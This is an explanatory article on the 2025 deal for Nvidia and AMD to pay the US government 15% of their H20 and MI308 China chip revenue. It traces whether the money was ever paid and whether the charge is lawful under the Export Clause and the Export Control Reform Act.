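# The August 2025 deal for Nvidia and AMD to pay the US government 15% of China chip sales

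## What was announced in August 2025

On 11 August 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia, the leading American maker of artificial-intelligence chips, would give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 chip in China in return for permission to ship it there. According to press reports and a US official, the same terms applied to AMD, a smaller American rival, for its own China chip, the MI308. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, swore in December 2026 that the company had not paid any of the 15%, as Gooding reported in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Much of the coverage had treated the arrangement as a finished deal, and many accounts still do.

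### Export licences and the two chips

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. Most American exports do not need one. When a licence is required, the exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, and states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. BIS can approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. A licence does not oblige anyone to buy, so a company can hold licences and still ship very little.

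Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 are accelerators, processors that do the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The US government had barred both companies from selling their best accelerators to China without a licence, so each made a weaker one that stayed within the limits. Nvidia based the H20 on its existing Hopper chip design and adapted it to the American restrictions, as heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* explained. AMD cut down its MI300X to make the MI308. Neither chip needed a licence until the spring of 2025.

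### From the April halt to the August licences

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence after all. According to Data Center Dynamics, press reports days before Nvidia disclosed this had claimed that the administration had dropped the idea after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club in Florida.

Nvidia (2025) described the new requirement in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory), its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. The previous limits were mainly on computing speed, which is how the H20 had passed. The government said it was addressing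 the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would hold for the "indefinite future". Nvidia expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves.

A day later, AMD (2025) said in its own filing that the requirement applied to the MI308 and might cost it up to about $800 million. It said it would apply for licences but had no assurance of getting them. Both companies therefore entered the summer with products they had made only for China and could not sell there unless BIS agreed.

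In July, Huang met Trump at the White House, and shortly afterwards Nvidia announced that it would be allowed to resume H20 sales as part of a trade truce with Beijing, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Meets With Nvidia's Huang as Chip Tariffs Loom*. AMD said that the Commerce Department would review its licence applications. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played down the H20, telling CNBC that it was only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, a remark that Good Morning America later quoted. But the companies still had only the prospect of licences. In the second week of August, Nvidia was still saying that it had not shipped an H20 to China for months.

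Huang returned to the White House on Wednesday 6 August. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Meets With Nvidia's Huang as Semiconductor Tariffs Near* (2025), published that afternoon, reported that he and Trump were meeting that day, and the longer version in Transport Topics gives the same date, citing an unnamed administration official. Some accounts wrongly put the visit on Friday 8 August, when the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences. Whoever first gave that date probably confused the two events. At the time, the visit seemed to be about tariffs. Trump was about to announce them on foreign-made semiconductors, and Nvidia, which has most of its chips made in Taiwan, wanted an exemption.

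The Financial Times first reported the 15% arrangement on Sunday 10 August. Bloomberg got the same terms that evening from a person who asked for anonymity to discuss internal deliberations. Lowenkron and Sasso wrote in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (2025) that Nvidia would share 15% of its H20 revenue in China, and AMD 15% of its MI308 revenue there, to secure export licences. They also cited a separate Financial Times report that the first licences came two days after Huang met the president, which again places the meeting on the Wednesday.

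### What Trump said on 11 August

Trump confirmed Nvidia's part of the deal the next morning, at a White House news conference about policing in Washington, DC, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *The President's News Conference* (2025). When a reporter asked about the administration's agreement to let "advanced" Nvidia and AMD chips go to China, Trump interrupted to dispute the description. He said the H20 was "obsolete", an old chip that China already had "in a different form", and that the Chinese company Huawei made one that did the same job. People who study the chips disagree about whether that is true.

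In CNN's rush transcript, *Trump Deploys National Guard to D.C* (2025), Trump says he told Huang that he wanted 20% in exchange for approval, for the country and not for himself. By Trump's account, Huang replied, "would you make it 15?" Trump went on, "So we negotiate a little deal." He likened the export control to a "restrictive covenant", a term from property law for a promise that limits what an owner may do with land, and said that Nvidia should pay because he was giving it a release. The holder of a covenant over a neighbour's land can sell a release from it, but it is far less clear whether a government may sell a release from an export control, and press reports that same day called the arrangement potentially unconstitutional.

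The 20% figure is easy to confuse with numbers from a later negotiation over Nvidia's H200 chip. In December 2026 Huang told members of Congress that Trump had started at 50%, turned down Huang's offer of 15%, and settled on 25%. The rejected offer was the same rate agreed in the August 2025 deal. The H200 is a more powerful chip that the government cleared for China in December 2025 under a separate charge, as Cameron explained in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026).

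Trump also raised the possibility of a further deal for Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation of chips. He called it "super-duper advanced" and said he would not sell it to China as it stood, but might agree to "a somewhat enhanced, in a negative way, Blackwell", meaning one weakened by "30 percent to 50 percent". He expected Huang to come back to discuss it.

*Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (Ruwitch, 2025), an NPR report, mistook those percentages for the government's share of Blackwell revenue. The transcript shows that Trump was talking about performance. He used the figures to explain what he meant by a negatively enhanced chip, and a moment later he compared the idea to selling another country fighter jets with 20% less than the American version. He named no price for Blackwell.

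The reporter's question mentioned AMD, but Trump's answer dealt only with Nvidia, its chips and Huang, an omission Ruwitch noted at the time. The Associated Press nonetheless wrote that Trump had confirmed the terms for both firms, in a story that ran as Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025). Better evidence that the deal included AMD comes from Bloomberg's anonymous source and from a US official who confirmed the two-company arrangement to a reporter for the Washington newspaper The Hill, according to its article *Trump's DC takeover sends national shock waves*.

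### The White House, the Treasury and the companies

The next day a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, how the arrangement had come about, whether Trump had also asked AMD for 20%, and whether other companies or products would follow. Leavitt did not answer the question about AMD's rate. According to the transcript in CNN's *White House Holds Press Briefing; CDC Shooting Investigation* (2025), she said that "right now, it stands with these two companies" but that it could perhaps expand to others, and she called it a "creative idea and solution" from the president and his trade team. She added that the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics, and referred further questions to the department.

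By the reported dates, Commerce had begun issuing H20 licences four days before this statement. The government had therefore started granting licences before it had worked out how, or on what legal basis, it would collect its 15%.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview with Bloomberg on 13 August that similar arrangements could appear in other industries over time: "now that we have the model and the beta test, why not expand it?" A beta test is a trial release of software to a limited group of users before the general launch. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others* (2025) reported the remark the same day. Lichtenberg's *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a 'model'* (2025) reported that Bessent said the money would go towards paying down the national debt and hinted that taxpayers might get something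 further if the scheme did well.

Bessent also defended the sales on strategic grounds, in remarks quoted by the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2025). He argued that selling the H20 could make Nvidia's chips the standard on which Chinese technology developed, while the United States kept its advanced chips at home. He described the H20 as "four, five, six levels down the chip stack". Of his two arguments for the arrangement, influence over Chinese industry and income for the Treasury, only the second concerned the 15%.

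The companies said much less. Nvidia said, "We follow rules the U.S. government sets for our participation in worldwide markets," and added that it hoped export rules would let America compete in China and elsewhere. A spokesperson declined to elaborate to NPR and did not confirm the 15%. AMD did not immediately respond to Bloomberg or NPR, and Oelofse reported in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (2025) that it had not responded to Reuters either. Nvidia's generic wording committed it only to following rules, and in mid-August there was no rule about a 15% payment.

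### Which sales the 15% covered

The 15% share applied only to Nvidia's revenue from the H20 in China and AMD's revenue from the MI308 in China. Bloomberg, on 10 August, and The Hill both reported these terms, and Trump said, "I released them only from the H20." The deal is often misread as covering everything the two companies earned in China. Zuhair, writing for the technology site Wccftech, described it as a share of the "revenue coming from China", and the headlines of more careful reports, with phrases such as "15% of China chip sales", can be misread the same way.

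The arrangement covered only the H20 and the MI308, not the other products the two companies sell in China, such as graphics cards for video games and processors for ordinary computers. Oelofse projected that the companies' combined sales in the Chinese market would exceed $25 billion. Fifteen per cent of $25 billion is $3.75 billion, but this is a correct estimate of the government's share only if all the projected sales came from those two chips.

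The 15% was a share of revenue, not profits. A reporter used the word "profits" in a question on 11 August, Trump did not correct it, and Export Compliance Daily repeated it. A share of revenue is a heavier charge because the company owes it before subtracting costs. On a chip that sells for $10,000 and costs $5,000 to make and deliver, 15% of revenue is $1,500 and 15% of profit is $750.

### How much weight the statements can bear

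Trump's account is good evidence of what he wanted and, at least from his side, of how the bargaining went. He took part in it and described it in public, where Huang was free to contradict him. Bessent's remarks are good evidence that the administration hoped to use the model again. The evidence that Nvidia and AMD "agreed to pay" is weaker. An oral understanding between a president and a chief executive may be real and still leave open who owes what, from what date, and under what authority.

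None of Trump, Leavitt or Bessent pointed to a signed agreement, a regulation or any money received. Leavitt's answer is some evidence that there was no signed agreement or regulation, because she was defending the arrangement and had every reason to present it as settled. As of 27 August, the government had still not specified what regulations it might use to make Nvidia pay, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*.

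## Whether the 15% was ever paid: company filings and sworn testimony

On 27 August 2025, sixteen days after Trump's news conference, Nvidia described the status of the arrangement in its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and on a conference call with financial analysts. Companies can face lawsuits and penalties for misleading investors, so they word such statements carefully, and Nvidia's wording was much weaker than Trump's. Nvidia wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" that the government would receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had published no regulation to that effect.

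### The August 2025 filing

The government granted licences in August for certain H20 products and certain customers in China, according to passages from the filing quoted by the business news site Capital Brief. Nvidia added that "we have not generated any revenue or shipped any H20 products" under those licences. Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts the same on the *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and said that officials had begun reviewing licence applications in late July. Fortune (2025) reported that officials had begun issuing licences in July, probably misreading her remark. The August date given for the licences in the filing matches press reports that the first ones came on the 8th.

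In Nvidia's August filing, the word "expectation" describes what the government wanted. Nvidia did not write that it had agreed to pay or that it owed anything. The filing is weaker evidence on whether Nvidia would have paid, because there were no sales to which the 15% would apply, and Nvidia could have written the same sentences even if it fully intended to pay.

Nvidia warned its shareholders of risks from the deal even though the president had announced it as settled. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025) the next day, the company said that any request for a percentage of its revenue might expose it to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that faced no such arrangement. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves if things go wrong, so this was not a forecast of a lawsuit.

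### H20 sales after the licences

In its results announcement, Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to China-based customers for the quarter that ended on 27 July. This figure doesn't show whether the 15% was paid, because the quarter closed before BIS had granted any of the August licences. The relevant evidence is the statement that nothing had shipped under those licences by late August.

Nvidia did sell about $650 million of H20s during the same quarter to a customer outside China. Neither the restrictions nor the 15% arrangement covered that sale. The sale let Nvidia release $180 million that it had set aside against H20 stock it might never sell. Fortune described the $180 million on 27 August as additional revenue, but Kress explained that it increased gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. Without it, the margin would have been 72.3% instead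 of 72.7%.

For the next quarter, Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $54 billion, assuming no H20 shipments to China. Kress said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical issues" eased, and more if more orders came in. That range was plausible given the chip's past sales. H20 revenue had just fallen by $4 billion from the previous quarter, leaving only the $650 million sale, so the previous quarter's total must have been a little over $4.5 billion, near the top of Kress's range.

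Sales fell far short of that range. In November 2025 Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending 26 October. Even if all of those chips went to China under licence, that is 1% of the $5 billion top of the range and 2.5% of the $2 billion bottom. Beijing was discouraging purchases by then, and in December the US government cleared the much more powerful H200, which gave Chinese buyers less reason to buy the H20.

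So Nvidia had very little licensed revenue on which it could have owed 15%. If it had paid 15% on all $50 million, the government would have received $7.5 million.

### Teter's testimony

The direct evidence on payment came more than a year after the deal. On 2 December 2026, the House of Representatives' Foreign Affairs Committee and its Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) questioned Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026) states that Teter testified under oath before the chairmen and senior Democrats of both committees. The chairmen released the 183-page transcript on 7 December.

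The committees were mainly investigating how Nvidia complied with export controls, particularly its dealings with Megaspeed, a customer that Singapore's government was investigating. In the exchange about the H20 that Gooding quoted, Teter said the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay 15%, nearly the same phrase as in the August 2025 filing. He said he had replied that "we're not going to do that because there's no regulation, no statute", and he cited the Export Control Reform Act and the Constitution as obstacles. He said Nvidia had shipped a small amount under the licences and "didn't pay any 15 percent" on it.

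This testimony is strong evidence at least that Nvidia had not paid. As general counsel, he would know if the company had made such an unusual payment to the government, particularly since he had personally advised against it. Lying to Congress is a crime, and a false denial would have been easy to expose because a payment would have left records at both Nvidia and the Treasury. His remark that little had shipped also fits the $50 million figure.

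Teter had a reason to deny that Nvidia had paid, since he believed the payment had no legal basis. But he was not especially protective of the company elsewhere in the interview. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) gives an example. Members asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang, a businesswoman involved with that company and no relation. Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". The Republican chairmen, who were harshly critical of Nvidia, thanked him for his candour.

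Teter also knew the licensing process firsthand. According to the committee, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him draft security conditions for H200 sales in early 2026, and Teter collected comments on them from Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. The White House had sent Teter's lawyers an instruction about executive privilege, the president's power to keep some internal communications confidential. Teter said he had not read the instruction and that it had not restricted his answers.

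The government granted the licences and let at least some chips ship. If Nvidia shipped H20s under licence without paying, payment was not, in practice, a condition of shipping. The common description of the deal as a payment "in exchange for" licences then seems inconsistent with what happened after the deal.

The quoted testimony does not show when Nvidia refused. Teter gave no date for his objection and did not name the officials who heard it. He may have raised it before 11 August, in which case Trump announced terms that Nvidia's top lawyer had already rejected. He may instead have raised it afterwards, when the government asked for the money. The wording of the August filing suggests that Nvidia had decided its position by the end of that month.

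Teter's account also doesn't prove that Trump invented the bargain. A chief executive can accept a rate in conversation, and his general counsel can then refuse to send any money until a law or regulation provides for it. Cameron reported that Huang, testifying the day before Teter, said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% on future sales of its Blackwell chips. This suggests that Nvidia objected much more to the lack of a legal basis than to paying.

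Teter's denial got little attention at first. The Foreign Affairs Committee's list of five takeaways, published on the evening of the interview, covered Megaspeed, the H200 conditions and Nvidia's compliance, but not his denial. Cameron's article, published on 5 December, two days before the transcript, still said that Nvidia and AMD had "agreed to share" 15% of their revenue from the sales. That wording is defensible as a description of the August 2025 announcement, but a reader would naturally assume that the companies had gone on to share the revenue.

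### AMD

Teter could speak only for Nvidia. The evidence on AMD differs because AMD said it would pay the 15% and had substantial sales on which to pay it.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said on 4 December 2025 that the company was ready to pay the 15% on its China shipments. AMD later reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, nearly eight times Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October. At 15%, the government's share of AMD's sales would have been about $58.5 million.

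It is unclear whether AMD paid. Su's statement is good evidence that AMD was willing to pay in early December, but the company may still have been waiting for a bill. The government would also have needed a way to charge AMD, and the lack of a regulation or statute that Teter described applied to AMD as well as Nvidia. AMD's lawyers could have raised the same objection, but they may not have, and AMD might have paid anyway to stay on good terms with the administration.

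AMD's sales figure does not show whether it paid the 15%, because a company can report its revenue in full whether or not it later passes some of it on. If AMD thought it probably owed the money and could estimate the amount, American accounting rules would require it to record the cost as an accrual before paying it. But $58.5 million is small for a company of AMD's size, which could include it in a broader line of its accounts without naming it. A filing that does not mention the 15% would therefore be weak evidence that AMD had not paid. An explicit statement from the company, or a receipt at the Treasury, would be much better evidence either way.

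### How much money was at stake

According to early headlines, the government would likely receive more than $2 billion from the arrangement. At 15%, that would require more than $13.3 billion in sales. The table compares that $13.3 billion with the sales Nvidia thought possible in August 2025 and the sales the two companies later reported.

| Sales | Amount | 15% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to produce $2 billion for the government | $13.3 billion | $2 billion |
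| H20, top of Nvidia's possible range for one quarter | $5 billion | $750 million |
| H20, bottom of the same range | $2 billion | $300 million |
| MI308 in China, last quarter of 2025 | $390 million | $58.5 million |
| H20, quarter to 26 October 2025 | $50 million | $7.5 million |

The headline figure was not absurd when it appeared. Nvidia alone would have reached $13.3 billion of sales in about eight months at $5 billion a quarter, or in about twenty months at $2 billion a quarter. Both calculations assume that Chinese customers would keep buying at that pace and that the government would find a way to collect.

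The last two rows add up to $66 million, about a thirtieth of $2 billion, but they cover only one reported quarter for each company, not the life of the arrangement. Both amounts are calculations of what 15% would have been, and Teter swore that Nvidia paid none of its part. The most the government could have received for those quarters at the announced rate is therefore AMD's $58.5 million, and there is no firm evidence that it received that.

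### The other percentages

Huang described the later bargaining, from 50% down to 25%, to the same two committees on 1 December 2026. Cameron linked Huang's account to the H200, and the final figure supports that reading because nobody reported a 25% rate for the H20. Huang's account therefore does not contradict Trump's remark about first asking for 20%. Trump could have opened at 20% for the older H20 in August and at 50% for the better H200 later that year.

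Some coverage made it easy to attach these figures to the wrong chip. Wingfield's *Huang Says Trump Asked for 50% of Nvidia China Chip Sales* states in its opening summary that Trump had wanted half of the company's chip sales in China, without saying which chip. A reader who knew only about the August 2025 deal could easily conclude that the 15% had started as 50%.

Huang was generally not a forthcoming witness. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) counts 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". The chairmen were attacking him when they published that count, and many of the questions they listed concerned Megaspeed and his personal conduct. But he was specific about the rates, and he had little obvious reason to invent an opening demand of 50% that embarrassed a president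 whose goodwill he needed.

Teter described a looser discussion than either negotiation. According to Gooding's article, Trump "was casting around" and asking what would happen to Nvidia's business if he added a fee of 5%, 10%, 15% or 25%. Teter said Huang's part was to explain the commercial consequences. The list includes the rates later attached to both chips but neither of the reported opening demands, 20% and 50%, so it probably illustrates how Trump talked about the idea rather than recording successive offers. Teter's account also leaves out the counter-offer that Huang had described under oath the day before. Huang is the better witness on that point because he was describing his own offer.

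Any money the government collects on H200 sales to China would not show that Nvidia had paid the 15% on the H20, because the H200 falls under a separate 25% charge. The H200 numbers are also far larger than the H20's. The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms, according to files that the Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 and Cameron cited, though the number shipped may be much lower.

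## Whether the charge is lawful: the Constitution, export law and the courts

Gooding reported that Teter gave the committees two legal grounds for refusing the 15%: the Constitution's ban on export taxes and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS issues licences. Most of the lawyers and tax specialists who have written about the deal share his doubts. No court appears to have ruled on the arrangement. ECRA is probably the harder obstacle for the government, because the constitutional ban may not cover chips that are shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

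### The Export Clause and its cases

The Constitution's Export Clause (Article I, Section 9, Clause 5) reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 pressed for it because their states depended on crop exports and they feared that a Congress under northern control would raise too much of its revenue from the South. James Madison proposed letting Congress tax exports by a two-thirds vote. The delegations rejected that compromise six to five, then adopted the complete ban seven to four, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Export Taxation Clause*.

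Courts have to decide when an article becomes an export, since almost anything might end up abroad. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *A. G. Spalding & Bros. v. Edwards* (1923), a firm in Venezuela had ordered baseballs and bats through merchants in New York. Spalding, the manufacturer, marked the packages for Venezuela and handed them to a steamship company. A federal law taxed manufacturers' sales of such goods. The Court held that the government could not tax this sale, because the handover that completed it also began the export. It made no difference that the tax also applied to bats and balls sold in the United States. The government could still have taxed the goods while Spalding was making them.

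In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a federal tax of four cents on the dollar on premiums paid to foreign insurers. IBM's foreign subsidiaries often bought such insurance for products IBM shipped to them, and IBM sued to recover the tax it had paid for 1975 to 1984. The government conceded that, under a 1915 precedent, this counted as a tax on the goods themselves, but argued that the Export Clause should allow taxes that treat exports no worse than other trade. The Court rejected that argument by six votes to two, holding that Congress may not tax goods in export transit at all. The two dissenters thought that insurance was a separate service from the goods. Their view would not help the government much here, because the 15% is charged on the price of the chips.

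The closest case to the chip arrangement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998). Congress had imposed a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of commercial cargo to fund harbour maintenance. When U.S. Shoe sought a refund for exports from the spring of 1994, the government argued that the charge was a user fee, meaning a charge for a government service that matches how much the payer uses it. The Court agreed that exporters can owe user fees, but ruled unanimously that this charge was a tax because the value of cargo is a poor guide to how much a ship uses a harbour, which depends on the ship's size, its time in port and the services it needs, such as dredging.

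The Court took its model of a genuine user fee from *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Tobacco for export was exempt from a federal tax, but each package had to carry a stamp to prevent fraud, and the stamp cost 25 cents (later 10). The price did not depend on the size of the package or the value of the tobacco, and it was not excessive relative to the cost of running the exemption. The Court therefore treated it as payment for a service. It also quoted a warning from *Pace* that judges must look at "things rather than names", so a charge does not become a user fee just because the government calls it one.

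### The user-fee test on a $10,000 chip

Under the user-fee test, a court compares the charge with the government service the exporter uses. On a chip that sells for $10,000, the 15% charge is $1,500. Suppose, for illustration, that BIS spends $5,000 of staff time on one licence application. The charge would be $150,000 if the licence covered 100 of these chips and $15 million if it covered 10,000. BIS may have somewhat more to check in the larger order, but not a hundred times more. If Nvidia raised its price to $12,000, the government would get another $300 per chip for the same work.

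On a $10,000 chip, the harbour charge that the Court struck down in *U.S. Shoe* would have been $12.50. The 15% charge would be $1,500, or 120 times as much. It also lacks the kind of dedicated fund that the government relied on to defend the harbour charge, since Bessent said the money would go towards the national debt.

The government could argue that it bears the cost of checking that the chips do not reach the Chinese military, much as the tobacco stamps paid for preventing fraud. That would justify some fee under the Export Clause, but not one that rises with the price of the chip. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University who has studied the clause, told Fortune that he did not see how anyone could call the chip charge a user fee.

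### ECRA's ban on licence fees

Even a modest, cost-based fee would conflict with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Under 50 U.S.C. § 4815(c), "No fee may be charged in connection with" the "submission, processing, or consideration" of export licence applications. The ban also covers other requests that companies make under the export regulations.

The government's best reply is that the 15% is a charge on sales. Nvidia would owe nothing when it applied, and nothing later if it sold no chips. On that reading, Congress banned only ordinary application fees. But "in connection with" is a broad phrase, and Trump described the money as the price of his approval. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argued that the payment falls within the ban because it applies to the sales that the licences authorise. Dong, a former litigator who works for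 a legal advocacy group, wrote the article for the legal site Lawfare partly to encourage lawsuits, but her reading of the ban is still the more natural one.

Robert Goulder, an editor at a tax publication, was less sure. He said on the Tax Notes podcast *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports* that other rules allow the Treasury to collect fees for export licences, which made for "a little bit of a mixed record". He did not name those rules, and any that were regulations could not override a statute.

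Fifteen members of the House of Representatives called the arrangement unlawful in a letter to Trump on 11 September 2025, citing both the Export Clause and ECRA (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025). They also asked for a briefing on the arrangement's legal basis.

ECRA generally exempts BIS from the usual procedure for challenging a federal agency in court, but according to Dong, judges can still intervene when an agency plainly violates a specific and mandatory prohibition. Two earlier challenges to BIS failed because the plaintiffs could not identify such a prohibition. She thinks the fee ban's wording, "no fee may be charged", is as specific as a prohibition can be, and that ECRA does not block constitutional claims.

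### Who may impose a tax

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. An agency can charge for a service if a statute allows it, but raising general revenue requires a tax law. Dong relied on *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a specific service from charges that raise revenue. Trump told reporters that he had asked Huang to "pay us as a country something", which is hard to read as a request to cover BIS's costs.

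Ilya Somin, a law professor writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared the arrangement to ship money, a levy that Charles I of England collected without Parliament's consent before the English Civil War. Somin added that Parliament could have authorised ship money, whereas Congress cannot authorise an export tax. Congress could repeal ECRA's fee ban or pass a tax law, but it cannot override the Export Clause by statute. If the clause covers these sales, the 15% charge would need a constitutional amendment.

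### The defences

Clark Packard, a trade researcher at the same institute, told Reason for its article *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* that, leaving aside the separation of powers, the deal was likely to survive. He nevertheless disliked it as policy.

Packard first argued that the Export Clause stops Congress from taxing exports, but here the president was doing it. The clause's wording gives this argument little support, because it bans export taxes without naming Congress. The Supreme Court usually refers to Congress in these cases because Congress is the branch that can tax. Even if the clause does not bind the president, the government still has to explain where he got a taxing power that the Constitution gives to Congress, a problem Packard acknowledged.

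He also cited *Peck & Co. v. Lowe*, a 1918 case in which the Supreme Court let the government apply its ordinary income tax to an exporter. Somin replied that the tax in *Peck* was a general one that did not single out export income. The 15% applied to two companies, one chip from each, and one country. The tax in *Peck* also fell on net income, after costs, whereas the 15% falls on revenue from the goods themselves. *Peck* therefore seems a weak precedent for the deal.

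Packard's remaining reason is much stronger. The Export Clause protects articles "exported from any State", but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and AMD, makes the H20 and MI308 mainly in Taiwan, and a chip shipped directly from there to China never leaves an American state. In *Spalding*, the export began when the manufacturer handed the goods to a carrier in New York, whereas a direct shipment from Taiwan involves no handover in an American state. Dong conceded that some cases limit the clause to goods shipped from American soil, and said the Supreme Court had not settled the matter. This could defeat the Export Clause claim against the 15%, but not the ECRA claim, because BIS's licensing power, and the fee ban that comes with it, also cover re-exports, which include shipments of controlled products from one foreign country to another.

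#### Consent

Another defence is that the companies agreed to pay. It is doubtful that Nvidia did, since Teter testified that it refused. Somin argued that even if a company did agree, its consent would not make an unconstitutional tax lawful. Otherwise the government could charge extra taxes for military protection or criminal law enforcement and defend them by saying that the people who paid had agreed. Joseph Thorndike, Goulder's colleague on the Tax Notes podcast, doubted that the consent was real, because a company that did not pay could not make the sale. The Tax Policy Center, a research group, made the same objection.

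These critics made their arguments before Teter's testimony, which suggests that the payment may have been more optional than they assumed. A company can give the Treasury money voluntarily, and a gift is not a tax. But a payment made for fear of losing a licence is not a gift, so this defence works only if the government would have granted the licences anyway and the companies knew it. Trump's account of the bargain suggests otherwise.

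#### A condition on the licence

The government could also describe the payment as a condition on a licence that it had no duty to grant. BIS often attaches conditions to licences, and the law lets the government ban some exports entirely. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that a ban is economically like a tax of "infinity percent", so a 15% levy is less extreme. It can therefore seem odd that the government may not impose the milder measure.

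Talley was making a point about economics, and he also thought the deal resembled a "governmental shakedown". The Constitution lets Congress restrict foreign trade but forbids it to raise money by taxing exports, regardless of which hurts exporters more. The southern delegates wanted to keep export revenue out of the government's hands. Ordinary licence conditions, such as limits on who may use a chip, also reduce the danger that led to the export control, whereas a 15% payment changes neither the chip nor the buyer.

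ECRA also creates a problem for this defence because it forbids fees "in connection with" a licence application. The more closely the government ties the payment to the licence, the more clearly it is such a fee. If the government loosens the tie to avoid ECRA, no statute supports its demand for revenue.

### Who could sue

Somin thought the arrangement was unlawful but doubted that anyone would challenge it soon. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and a ruling could remedy. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest claims, but they seemed to prefer paying to losing the Chinese market again, and Somin suggested they might also fear retaliation from the White House.

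Exporters have sued over such charges when they had less to lose. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided U.S. Shoe's case, about 4,000 similar cases were pending in the Court of International Trade, although the charge was only 0.125%. Those companies had already paid and did not depend on the government's goodwill for a licence. Nvidia needed that goodwill, and by Teter's account it had nothing to recover.

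Dong thought that many others could sue. Her list includes:

- companies that compete with Nvidia and AMD for chip sales in China, such as Huawei
- cloud providers that rent computing power to Chinese customers, who might now buy chips instead
- AI companies whose Chinese rivals would get the chips
- American buyers who might face higher prices or longer waits
- Chinese buyers, if the charge raised their prices
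- states that tax the chip companies' profits

For the competitors, cloud providers, AI companies and American buyers, the harm comes from the licences, so Dong had to argue that the government would not have granted those licences without the payment. She relied on Trump's statements, which was reasonable in January 2026, but Teter's testimony has since weakened the link between the payment and the licences for the H20. A judge might well conclude that the unlawful demand did not cause the harm. Striking down the 15% charge might also leave the licences in force, which would not help a competitor.

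The charge itself would injure the states by reducing the profits they tax. If Nvidia had paid $7.5 million on its reported H20 sales, a state that attributed a tenth of Nvidia's profits to sales within its borders and taxed them at 9% would have lost $67,500. That might be enough for standing, which does not require a large loss, but Nvidia paid nothing, so the state lost nothing on its sales. A state would have a stronger case over AMD's sales if AMD paid. Goulder suggested that California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, or an unhappy shareholder could sue. He doubted the shareholder's chances, because a company with 85% of its China revenue is better off than one with none.

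Nobody appears to have sued over the 15%. Dong ended her article by urging someone to do so.

### The 25% tariff on the H200

The government gave its later charge on the H200 a different legal form. In December 2025 Heise's *AI Chips for China*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the government planned to bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review and collect an import duty before they went on to China. The Export Clause does not forbid import duties, and Congress has given the president some power to set them.

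On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation that put the duty into effect the next day. The duty covers certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. The chip then enters the United States, where an independent laboratory tests it before it goes to the licensed buyer in China. The importer owes 25% of the chip's value at the American border, or $2,500 on a chip valued at $10,000.

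Two provisions of the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) make the duty work like a charge on sales to China. The first exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, plus any other use that the Commerce Secretary finds helpful to the domestic industry. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* therefore described the tariff as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States". The second provision rules out drawback, the refund of import duty that a company can normally claim when it re-exports the goods. Otherwise, Nvidia could have recovered most of the duty once the chips left for China.

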